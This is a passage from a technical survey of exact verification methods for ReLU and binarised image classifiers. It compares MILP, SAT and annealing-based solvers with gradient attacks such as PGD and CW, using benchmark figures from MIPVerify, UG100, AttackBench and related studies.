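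*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise between the size of the encoding and its tightness. The method divides a unit's n inputs into N groups and treats each group's weighted sum as a single input. The encoding is as tight as the usual one when there is one group, and as tight as possible when each input has its own group. Each unit needs only N additional variables, and the encoding is equivalent to choosing 2ᴺ of the 2ⁿ inequalities in advance.

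Which weights are grouped together matters, as well as the number of groups. Tsay and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If each group contains one small and one large weight, the large weights dominate the limits of both groups, so these limits hardly constrain the inputs with small weights. Grouping weights of similar size avoids this. Solving two linear programs per group can tighten the limits further.

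They tested the method on three tasks, including fixed-budget verification and finding the nearest adversarial example in L1. It solved 25% more problems within an hour than the usual encoding and was 2.2 times faster on average on the problems it solved. This improvement is moderate, and much smaller than the differences between networks in the MIPVerify experiments.

Huchette and colleagues, who helped to develop both of these encodings, make only modest claims for them in the 2025 version of their survey. They describe the usual encoding as compact and simple, but say that its relaxation is often poor, which slows solving. Copying the inputs gives the tightest relaxation for each unit, yet often performs worse than expected. An intermediate number of groups can beat both extremes. Added inequalities tighten the relaxation but eventually make the program much larger, so practical implementations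 may generate them in only some of the cases of the branch-and-bound search.

All these encodings describe one ReLU at a time. Even if every unit has the tightest possible relaxation, the relaxation of the whole network is generally not tight, because combining the units adds looseness that these encodings don't remove. Huchette and colleagues conclude that standard solvers often cannot handle large networks. For networks with millions of units, even the linear program without binary variables can be too large. They observe that integer programming research has looked for tighter relaxations, whereas developers of verifiers often accept looser ones that are much faster to compute.

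## How close gradient attacks come to the true minimum

On four networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the images that had an adversarial example within the budget. Those percentages don't show how far the attack fell short. If the budget is 0.1, an attack whose closest adversarial example is at distance 0.101 counts as a failure, and so does an attack that finds no adversarial example at all. Two studies measured the shortfall by comparing the distance an attack reached with the minimum that a solver had proved, both on networks small enough for a solver to handle.

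### A binary search that starts from an attack

Carlini and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs, which classifies 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained a second network of the same shape on adversarial examples found by PGD, a defence known as adversarial training. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest input that the network would classify as each of the nine wrong digits, measuring distance in L∞ and in L1. This gave 90 searches for each combination of network and norm.

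Every search began with an example from the CW attack and ran a binary search between zero and that example's distance. A closer starting example reduces the number of calls to Reluplex, each of which takes a lot of computation. For the ordinary network, the CW examples had an average L∞ distance of 0.063, so about six halvings reach the precision of 0.001. Starting from a distance of 1 would take ten. In L1, the average starting distance was 7.55, which takes about thirteen halvings, and the extra ReLUs needed for the L1 distance make each call slower. Many searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

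| Network and norm | Searches finished | Average CW distance | Average proved minimum | Average improvement on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The CW attack was about 12% from the minimum in L∞ and about 6% in L1, excluding the second row, where too few searches finished. These percentages are averages over individual searches. In the last row, the average distances differ by only about 1%, so the larger relative gaps must have occurred where the CW distance was short.

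For the ordinary network, the finished searches are not typical. The averages that Carlini and colleagues give for all 90 L∞ searches imply that the CW examples in the 52 unfinished ones were about 0.078 from the original inputs, nearly twice as far as in the finished ones. Reluplex had found examples only about 2% closer on average when time ran out, and the true minimum distances remain unknown.

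### Why the attack sometimes stops early

In many individual cases, the proved minimum was 30% or 40% below the CW distance. At 40%, the attack's example is two thirds farther away than necessary. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to local minima. To test this, they moved the original image a small step towards the proved nearest example and started gradient descent there, and the search reached that example. Small steps in random directions did not help much, probably because a random step in 784 dimensions typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so it hardly moves the image towards the right region.

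When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong digit, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the proved examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest example for most of the wrong digits, as it did in the small network from the first section when the search started at 0.2. Because the errors cluster by image, 90 searches on ten images give much less information than 90 searches on different images would.

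The inventors of this kind of adversarial training hypothesised that attacks using only gradients are "universal", meaning that a defence that withstands them also withstands other attacks. Carlini and colleagues read their averages as support for this hypothesis. An average gap of 12% fits it, but ten images and one small architecture are thin evidence. The gaps of 40% matter more than the average to anyone who needs the distance for a particular image.

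### Proving that a defence works

The same searches show that adversarial training moved adversarial examples farther away rather than only making attacks fail. Across the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 on the ordinary network to 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 4.2.

The CW attack alone would have led to almost the same conclusion, since its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. For these 35 cases, the proof rules out the other possible explanation for that rise, that the attack had become worse at finding close adversarial examples. The attack's average gap from the true minimum was also about the same on both networks (12.3% and 11.2%), so there is no sign that training had made gradient searches less effective.

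Adversarial training did not help everywhere. In 7 of the 35 cases the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

Reluplex also finished far more searches on the adversarially trained network, even though its searches started from larger distances. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this network makes less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity. To check, they counted the ReLUs that switch on or off between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. This test is weak because it compares only two points, whereas the solver's work depends on how many ReLUs can switch anywhere within the distance it searches.

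### Optimising directly instead of asking repeatedly

Each call in a binary search covers much of the same region as the one before. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*, avoided this by turning Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm, into an optimiser. Marabou normally stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. The modified version, MarabouOpt, has an objective, such as the distance to minimise, and continues until it has proved its best solution optimal. It uses branch and bound, as MIPVerify does, but with Marabou's own rules for choosing and simplifying cases.

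Strong and colleagues compared three exact methods on aircraft, taxiway and MNIST networks, with a limit of two hours per problem. The aircraft networks are the 300-ReLU networks from the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied. The taxiway networks estimate an aircraft's position from a 16 × 8 pixel image and have 32 to 128 ReLUs. The MNIST networks have 10 or 20 layers and up to 800 ReLUs.

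| Problem | Number | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by binary search with Marabou | Solved by MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest adversarial image, MNIST | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Smallest change to one input, aircraft | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Largest output, taxiway | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Largest output, aircraft | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |

Direct optimisation beat the binary search on three of the four tasks, but on MNIST it solved only half as many problems as the binary search. Strong and colleagues were surprised by this and did not explain it. A likely reason is that the binary search starts at half the permitted distance. If it finds an adversarial example within that distance, it never has to search farther out, and a smaller region leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Even MIPVerify solved less than a third of the MNIST problems.

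They also compared the exact maxima for the aircraft and taxiway networks with those found by three gradient methods: the fast gradient method, PGD and L-BFGS, which estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients. The gradient results were often close to the true maxima, but some fell well short. L-BFGS came closest. Each method's median running time was below 0.4 seconds.

Fischetti and Jo used global optimisation to maximise the activation of hidden units in 2017. Strong and colleagues later suggested this as another use for global optimisers, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had explored it.

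### Seven attacks against MIPVerify

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether a program could check each input's robustness by attacking it as it arrives, and flag the input if the attack finds an adversarial example too close to it. The attack would not have to find the nearest example. If it always overestimated the distance by 10%, the program could correct for that.

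They used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they designed three architectures and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an extra penalty and pruning that make more ReLUs stable. The nine networks per dataset have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example, measured in L∞. MIPVerify then searched for the true minimum. To narrow the search, it used the distance found by the attacks, with a safety margin, as an upper limit.

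The distances found by the pool of attacks exceeded the proved minimum by 4.09% on average for MNIST and by 2.21% for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each pixel in steps of 1/255, and the excess was smaller than one such step for 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases. Marro and Lombardi published all the examples, from both the attacks and the solver, as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the proved minima.

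A single attack did much worse than the pool. The table shows each attack's average excess when run with the settings that favour quality over speed.

| Attack | Excess on MNIST | Excess on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method (similar to PGD) | 10.9% | 20.0%, with no example found for 8% of images |
| CW | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
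| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient method | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between classes, was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and follows the boundary towards the original. Its average excess on MNIST was larger than PGD's, but removing it from the pool raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, while removing PGD raised it only to 4.3%. The Brendel-Bethge attack evidently succeeds on images where the others fail. The fast gradient method and random noise added almost nothing to the pool.

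More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the Brendel-Bethge attack's excess was 509% with 5,000 iterations but 51% with the faster settings, which used 200. The slower version's step size was 100 times smaller, so it probably stopped well before it got close to the original image. For the whole pool, the faster settings gave an excess of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the slower ones.

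Gradient attacks were somewhat less accurate on adversarially trained networks, the kind whose robustness people most want to measure. For all six architectures, the pool was farther from the minimum on the network trained adversarially with PGD than on the normally trained one. The largest average excess was 8.8%, on an adversarially trained MNIST network whose normally trained version had an excess of 4.5%.

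An excess of this size fits the earlier finding that PGD fails most often on images whose minimum distortion is close to the budget. With a budget of 0.1, an attack that always overestimated that distortion by 11% would miss only the images whose minimum is between about 0.09 and 0.1.

### How predictable the error is

The attacks' error can be corrected only if it is regular as well as small. For each network, Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that predicts the true distance from the distance the attacks found. The average R², the share of the variation in the true distances that the line accounts for, was 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10.

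R² is high partly because the images vary a lot in their distance from a boundary. Even with an R² of 0.992, the line's typical error is about 9% of the standard deviation of the true distances. An R² near 1 therefore doesn't rule out large errors on a few images.

A cautious user would prefer an estimate that is almost never too high. Marro and Lombardi fitted lines designed to have only 1% of the true distances below them, and tested them on images not used in the fitting. For nearly every network and setting, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3%, but in one case it was 4.1%. Lines designed to have 99% of the true distances below them had as few as 90%.

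Such a line could be a statistical substitute for a proof, with a known failure rate of about one image in a hundred. But fitting it requires exact distances for many images on the same network, so it is available only for networks the solver can already handle. The failure rate also applies only to images like those used in the fitting, and an adversary who chooses the inputs could look for images where the line fails.

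### What the comparison cost

The full process, including MIPVerify, the slower attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, where one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. That is about 1.1 core-hours for each of the roughly 40,600 combinations of image and network. The faster attack settings took about 8 hours in total on a single desktop with a six-core processor and an ordinary graphics card, or 0.7 seconds per combination. The two figures are not directly comparable because of the graphics card and the test runs, but they clearly differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

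Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate networks that MIPVerify could still handle, and about three months tuning the attacks by hand. An attack with default settings would probably end up further above the true minimum.

### What these figures leave open

The networks are small and, above all, shallow. Five of the six architectures in UG100 have a single hidden layer, and the largest has 1,800 ReLUs. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies only 56% of the test images correctly. A deeper network can have many more linear pieces for the same number of ReLUs, which gives a gradient search more places to stop. The gap may be larger on the networks people use in practice, but neither study can show this.

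The averages also exclude the cases in which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum, which are 11.95% of the total for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. The share varies greatly between networks. For one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the solver proved the optimum for only 56% of the images, so the reported excess of 1.4% does not cover the other 44%. The excluded images may well be harder for attacks too, since a region with many unstable ReLUs is difficult for the solver and can also contain many local minima. If the excluded CIFAR-10 cases had an average excess of 10%, the overall average would rise from 2.2% to about 3.5%.

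Some evidence suggests that the exclusions do not distort the results badly. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, MIPVerify proved the optimum for every image under all three kinds of training, so no images were excluded. The pool's excess on those networks was between 2.1% and 3.1%, close to the average for the dataset.

A more serious limitation is that neither study tested a defence that distorts gradients. Some defences make the gradient vanish or point in useless directions while adversarial examples remain close by. The seven ICLR defences that later attacks broke show that results from existing attacks can be badly misleading. Normal training and adversarial training with PGD leave the gradient informative, so an excess of a few percent on networks trained these ways is no reason to trust an attack on a network whose defence distorts gradients, intentionally or not.

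### Using the best attack as the yardstick

Solvers usually cannot find the true minimum for full-size networks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead used the smallest distance found by any of many attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

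To score an attack, they plot the share of images still classified correctly against the perturbation budget. The closer an attack comes to the original images, the faster the curve falls and the smaller the area A under it. The score is

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

where A* is the area for the best result of all attacks on each image. A₀ is the area if no attack succeeded at all, up to the budget at which the combined attacks fool the network on every image. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%.

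If the best attacks on two images find adversarial examples at 0.04 and 0.08, and another attack finds them at 0.05 and 0.08, then A₀ is 0.08, A* is 0.06 and A is 0.065, so that attack scores 75%. If the true minimum for the first image were 0.02 and every attack had missed it, nobody would notice without a solver. Measured against the true minima, the attack would score only 50%, and the combined best result would score 67% instead of 100%.

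On CIFAR-10, the best L∞ attack was a version of PGD that adapts its step size and tries several target classes, and it scored 97.6%. The best scores in the other norms were 98.4% in L0, 93.2% in L1 and 92.9% in L2. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks helps here as well. Scores also depended heavily on the implementation. One L1 attack scored about 91% in its original version but 26% in another library, where the default settings used up the queries on five random starts.

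UG100 gives a rough idea of how much comparing an attack with the best result from a pool of attacks understates its distance from the true minimum, because both the pool's best result and the true minimum are known there. On MNIST, PGD's distances were 11.0% above the true minimum but only about 6.6% above the best from the pool of seven attacks, which is the figure a benchmark without a solver would have reported. AttackBench's pool of over a hundred implementations should come closer to the minimum, but the networks in AttackBench are far larger and deeper, and nobody has measured the remaining gap on them.

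The gap could be largest for defences that distort gradients. Cinà and colleagues included one such network, but all their attacks use gradients. If the defence misleads them all in the same way, the combined result is also too large, and each attack can still score highly. An exact solver avoids this problem because it doesn't search by gradient.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to AttackBench, uses the same reference, the combined result of all tested attacks within a fixed number of queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call this combined result the attack frontier and build small groups of attacks that approach it with few queries. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the score most per query. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 queries because more rarely help.

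They compared these groups with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks used as the standard test on a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On 13 defences that they had not used to build the groups, a group with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 in L2, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In L1, a group with 12,000 queries did at least as well on all 13. In L∞, the best result was 10 of the 13.

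Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack because its users cannot tell how far its result is from the worst case. Their own score solves only part of that problem. It measures how far a group of attacks is from the full pool, which scores 100% by definition, even if much closer adversarial examples exist. Adding a new attack can lower the frontier but never raise it, so a score that is high today may fall later.

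Limiting the possible error of an attack requires a lower bound on the true minimum distance, which on larger networks usually comes from an incomplete verifier. If that bound is as loose as the L∞ bounds in Tjeng and colleagues' tests, it could not rule out an adversarial example less than half as far away, even when the attack has found the exact minimum.

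## Binarised networks, where gradients are unreliable

Some defences distort the gradient so that attacks fail. Binarised networks have an uninformative gradient even without such a defence, because their hidden units can output only −1 or +1. Their weights are also limited to these two values, so a chip can replace most multiplications with fast single-bit operations. This makes the networks attractive for small devices with little memory or power.

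A hidden unit computes the weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs sign(z), which is +1 if z is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Batch normalisation shifts the sum, so each unit has its own threshold. The input pixels usually aren't restricted to +1 and −1, and the last layer outputs the class scores without applying the sign function.

The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero. The scores are therefore constant over all images that share an activation pattern, and their derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so a plain gradient search never moves. Training has the same problem, and the usual remedy is to use the derivative of a different function. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) describes a common substitute that equals the input sum z when z is between −1 and 1 and sign(z) otherwise, so its derivative is 1 within that range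 and 0 outside it. Gradient attacks on binarised networks can use the same substitute.

### A substitute that points the wrong way

Consider a binarised network with one pixel x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units,

h₁ = sign(x − 0.3), h₂ = sign(x − 0.8), h₃ = sign(x − 0.9),

and the output f(x) = h₁ − h₂ − h₃. The output is 1 below x = 0.3, 3 from there to 0.8, 1 from 0.8 to 0.9, and −1 above that. Suppose the network reports class B when f is at least 2 and class A otherwise. The input x = 0.2 belongs to class A, and the nearest input of class B is 0.3, only 0.1 away.

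An attack with a budget of 0.2 should succeed easily, but it fails if it follows the estimated slope. At x = 0.2 the three sums are −0.1, −0.6 and −0.7. All lie between −1 and 1, so each substitute derivative is 1, and the estimated slope of f is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The attack therefore moves left to x = 0, where f is still 1. The substitute gives all three units equal weight, although only h₁ can switch within the budget.

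A narrower substitute would help here. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the derivative 1 − tanh²(αz), a bump around zero that narrows as α grows. With α = 1, the estimated slope in the example is −0.36, which is still wrong. With α = 3, it is 0.75, and the attack succeeds. But no value of α works everywhere. With a narrow bump, the estimate depends only on the nearest switches, and sometimes an attack has to pass one unhelpful switch to reach several helpful ones. Jia and Rinard therefore choose α again in each round of training, using the value that makes PGD succeed most often.

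Khalil and colleagues show the same problem in a network with three hidden layers of 30 units. When they vary a single input, the scores of the real network and its smooth substitute differ so much that the gradient is of little use. They also cite an earlier study in which binarised networks withstood gradient attacks better than ordinary networks, though this may reflect weak attacks rather than robust networks.

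### An exact attack and a faster heuristic

Exact attacks on models without gradients came before those on binarised networks. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied boosted trees and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, so its output is also piecewise constant. They used a MILP to find the nearest input with a different label, and a faster algorithm that does not guarantee the nearest one. Both kinds of ensemble were extremely easy to fool on a digit recognition task.

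Khalil and colleagues take the same two-part approach to binarised networks. Their MILP gives each hidden unit a binary variable h, which is 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. If the unit's sum z lies between l and u, two constraints link z and h:

- z ≤ u·h
- z ≥ l·(1 − h)

The second constraint requires z ≥ 0 when h = 1, and the first requires z ≤ 0 when h = 0. The objective is again to maximise the lead of one chosen wrong class within an L∞ budget. In the small example, x can range from 0 to 0.4, so h₂ and h₃ are always −1 and only h₁ needs a binary variable. Setting h₁ to +1 requires x ≥ 0.3 and gives f = 3, the true maximum.

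When z is zero, these constraints allow both outputs, although the network always gives +1. Kim and Luedtke (2025) avoid this error in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. They assume whole-number biases and a fixed set of grey levels, so each sum can take only certain values, and they place the threshold between two of these values.

The program quickly becomes too slow to solve as the network or the budget grows. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a budget of 0.01, the solver Gurobi found every optimum, in 27 seconds on average. With 200 units per layer, the average was 777 seconds. At larger budgets, most runs reached the time limit. Khalil and colleagues blame this largely on a weak LP relaxation. Narrower limits l and u help less than they do for a ReLU, because a sign unit jumps from −1 to +1 at z = 0. The relaxation allows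 every value in between at that point, however narrow the limits are.

Their heuristic, IProp, replaces the large program with a series of small ones that run backwards through the network:

1. Work out the ideal output of each unit in the last hidden layer. If the unit's weight is +1 for the wrong class and −1 for the predicted class, the ideal output is +1. If the weights are the other way round, it is −1. If they are equal, the unit makes no difference.
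2. Take as targets all units that already have their ideal output, plus a small random selection of those that do not.
3. Solve a small MILP for the outputs of the layer before that would meet as many targets as possible. If several solutions are equally good, prefer the one that changes the fewest current outputs.
4. Use that solution as the target for the next layer back, and repeat until the first hidden layer has its targets.
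5. Find a change to the pixels, within the budget, that meets as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
6. Run the changed image through the real network and keep it if the wrong class has gained on the predicted one.

The random selection in step 2 keeps the targets realistic, because a small budget is rarely enough to produce every ideal output at once. The selection starts at 5% of the layer's width and halves whenever five rounds bring no improvement.

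Khalil and colleagues tested the methods on 100 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Their eight networks had either two hidden layers of 100 to 500 units each or three to five hidden layers of 100 units each. Test accuracy was 90–95% on MNIST and 80–90% on FashionMNIST. Each attack had to make the network assign an image the label it had originally scored second-highest. The gradient baseline applied the fast gradient method repeatedly. The paper states a limit of three minutes per image for every method but also mentions 1,800 seconds for the MILP. An average of 777 seconds is possible only under the longer limit.

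"Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks" presents success rates only as bar charts. IProp's success rate was close to the MILP's on small networks with small perturbation budgets. It beat the gradient attack on nearly all networks at the budgets tested, which went as low as 0.005 per pixel. The gradient attack hardly improved after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise its success rate considerably.

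The gradient attack used the simple substitute that fails in the three-unit example, so a better substitute might have reduced IProp's lead. On one small convolutional network, Jia and Rinard raised PGD's success rate from 19.8% to 23.3% by replacing the simple substitute with the tanh version.

Only the full MILP can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and only when it finishes. IProp can solve each of its small programs to optimality and still miss an adversarial example, because it may choose outputs for one layer that no image within the budget can produce, when another choice would have worked. Each MILP proof covers only one wrong class, so proving an MNIST image robust takes nine programs. Kim and Luedtke combine them into one by adding binary variables that select the wrong class.

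Kim and Luedtke also tighten the program layer by layer, but forwards from the pixels. They solve small integer programs to find which combinations of outputs a layer can produce, including which units can never switch, and add the results as constraints to the main program. This extends Fischetti and Jo's idea of fixing stable units. They report that their method proves robustness against larger changes than earlier integer programs could handle in limited time. Unlike IProp, which is good at finding attacks, their method is good at proving that none exist.

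### Why satisfiability solvers suit these networks

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. Binarised units translate directly into such conditions. For example, a unit might have weights +1, −1 and +1, no bias, and inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃. If +1 means true and −1 means false, the unit only counts how many of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true, and its sum is positive exactly when at least two are.

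The solver sets one variable at a time and works out what follows. Once two of the three statements are true, the output must be true. If the output has to be false and one statement is already true, the other two must be false. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Unlike branch and bound, this search does not need LP bounds, which are weak for sign units. It also avoids the rounding errors that affect proofs about ordinary networks.

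*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) introduced an exact encoding of this kind and found that SAT solvers handled the yes-or-no question better than MILP solvers. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) used a similar approach for digits and traffic signs. Even with 90 minutes per property on 16 threads, the solver could still get stuck on some of them.

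One cause of the slowness is that standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". Translating counting conditions into clauses requires many extra variables. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a network with a few hundred units can easily produce millions of variables and clauses. Jia and Rinard instead extended a SAT solver to handle counting directly, by keeping a running count of the true and false statements in each condition. On every network, their solver, MiniSatCS, was faster on average than every alternative they tried, by a factor of 1.35 to about 5,100.

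### What PGD missed on binarised networks

Jia and Rinard then computed the exact adversarial accuracy of convolutional networks under L∞ changes. The small and large MNIST networks have the same layouts as the networks with 4,804 and 48,064 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified, but they use sign units instead of ReLUs, and many of their weights are zero. They tested each network in the table with the budget for which it was trained. PGD took 100 steps and used the adaptive substitute. The second-to-last column gives the share of vulnerable images on which PGD failed, excluding images that the network misclassified before any change.

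| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact accuracy | Missed by PGD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 51% | 0.016 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.7% | 66% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.3% | 80.7% | 66.4% | 51% | 0.015 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4% | 87.9% | 77.6% | 55% | 0.12 s |
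| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6% | 33.7% | 26.1% | 37% | 0.027 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.4% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 46% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.8% | 24.6% | 18.9% | 30% | 0.033 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% | 31% | 0.18 s |

PGD missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images, compared with 11% to 43% on Tjeng and colleagues' ReLU networks. It did even worse when the test budget exceeded the training budget. For the large MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.1 and tested with a budget of 0.3, PGD gave an accuracy of 87.0%, but the true accuracy was about 40%.

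PGD also ranked networks in the wrong order of robustness. Tested at 0.1, the small MNIST network trained at 0.1 had higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (93.5% against 91.7%), but lower exact accuracy (89.3% against 90.2%). The same reversal occurred with the large networks.

The short verification times depend heavily on how Jia and Rinard trained the networks. When they spread the zero weights more evenly over the layers of a small undefended MNIST network, the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002, while the total share of zero weights and the test accuracy hardly changed. With the same change, 65% of a sample of 40 images still remained unsolved after an hour for the large network trained at 0.3. They then added a training penalty that favours units whose output changes at a low count, since the solver can determine such outputs sooner. The average time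 fell from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, but test accuracy also fell, from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.9% to 35.2%.

The MNIST networks also make the solver's task easier by rounding each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which leaves only a few grey levels. A black pixel brightened by 0.1, or even 0.3, still rounds to zero. No permitted change to the black background can therefore affect the network's output, so the solver has far fewer inputs to consider.

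Jia and Rinard compared their results with published ones for ReLU networks of the same layouts, verified by mixed-integer programming. Their method was 338 to 2,441 times faster, including the time to set up each problem, but the ReLU network had the higher proven accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, 45.9% of the images were proven robust for the small ReLU network and 26.1% for the binarised one. In the other two comparisons, the mixed-integer solver left 24% and 5% of the ReLU network's images undecided. These figures do not support the idea that binarised networks are inherently more robust.

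A SAT solver, like a MILP solver, accepts extra conditions. Jia and Rinard combined the two MNIST networks trained at 0.3 into a pair that rejects any image on which they disagree, so an attack has to make both give the same wrong answer. The solver took 0.003 seconds per image on average and found such an attack for 17.2% of the images, compared with 33.6% and 22.4% for the two networks separately.

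### Proofs that another program can check

A proof of robustness can be wrong if the solver that produced it has a bug. Yang and colleagues built a solver that also handles counting directly, and that records its reasoning so that a separate, formally verified program can check each step. During development, these checks exposed a bug that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

They tested the new solver on 125 problems with no adversarial example, with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool. It proved all 125, and its checker confirmed 124 of those proofs. CaDiCaL, a leading solver that accepts only clauses, proved 77, and its checker confirmed them all. RoundingSat, which accepts weighted sums of true-or-false variables, proved 123, but its checker finished only 67.

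Yang and colleagues also estimated how many adversarial inputs exist within a budget, whereas a successful gradient attack shows only that at least one exists. Their counter adds random conditions, each removing about half the solutions, until the solver can list the rest. It then scales that count back up. With at least 80% probability, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Their tools gave fully checked results for 86% of these counting problems, compared with 4% for the best alternative.

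### Quadratic formulations for annealing hardware

Since 2022, researchers have also tried to verify networks with quantum annealers and similar hardware. These machines search for low values of a quadratic function of binary variables, which is called quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO). Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, expressed the attack on a binarised network as a QUBO problem.

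A QUBO has no constraints, so each condition has to become a penalty. For a unit that is on when at least two of its three inputs are on, the penalty is

(2y + a − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)²,

where every variable is 0 or 1, y is the output and a is an auxiliary variable. The smallest possible penalty is zero if y is correct and at least 1 if it is not. The full objective adds all the penalties to the number of flipped pixels.

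Singh and colleagues give each penalty a weight of 1, the same as one flipped pixel. A solution that flips no pixels but breaks one or two conditions can therefore score better than a genuine adversarial example with five flips. They found that the best solutions met all the conditions, but even a proven minimum is not guaranteed to meet them. A weight larger than the maximum number of flips would remove this problem.

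They compared four solvers on a single problem, a two-class MNIST network with three hidden layers and three hidden units. Up to 15 pixels could flip, which gave 113 variables and 1,273 conditions.

| Solver | Conditions met | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,273 | 61.4 s |
| Simulated annealing on an ordinary computer | 1,273 | 3.6 s |
| Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip | 1,273 | 0.37 s |
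| D-Wave's quantum annealer, best of 5,000 samples | 356 | 0.72 s |

The quantum annealer did not come close to a valid solution. Its qubits have few direct connections, whereas this problem links almost every variable to many others. The Digital Annealer was 168 times faster than Gurobi, but Gurobi was also solving the quadratic version. A fairer test would have run Gurobi on the usual MILP, or a SAT solver on the original network, since MiniSatCS takes well under a second on networks with thousands of units.

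Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated a special-purpose chip for the same formulation in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*. They accepted solutions that broke some conditions, then ran the resulting images through the network to check whether the label changed. Over six problems with 2,000 attempts each, the simulated chip found more adversarial examples than simulated annealing on two and fewer on four. They projected their speed and power figures from a smaller chip. The networks distinguish only the digits 0 and 1, with accuracies of 16%, 70% and 56%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attacks could flip between a quarter and a third of the pixels. Success under these conditions is weak evidence about how the method would perform on accurate networks. Like gradient attacks, annealing hardware alone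 cannot prove robustness.

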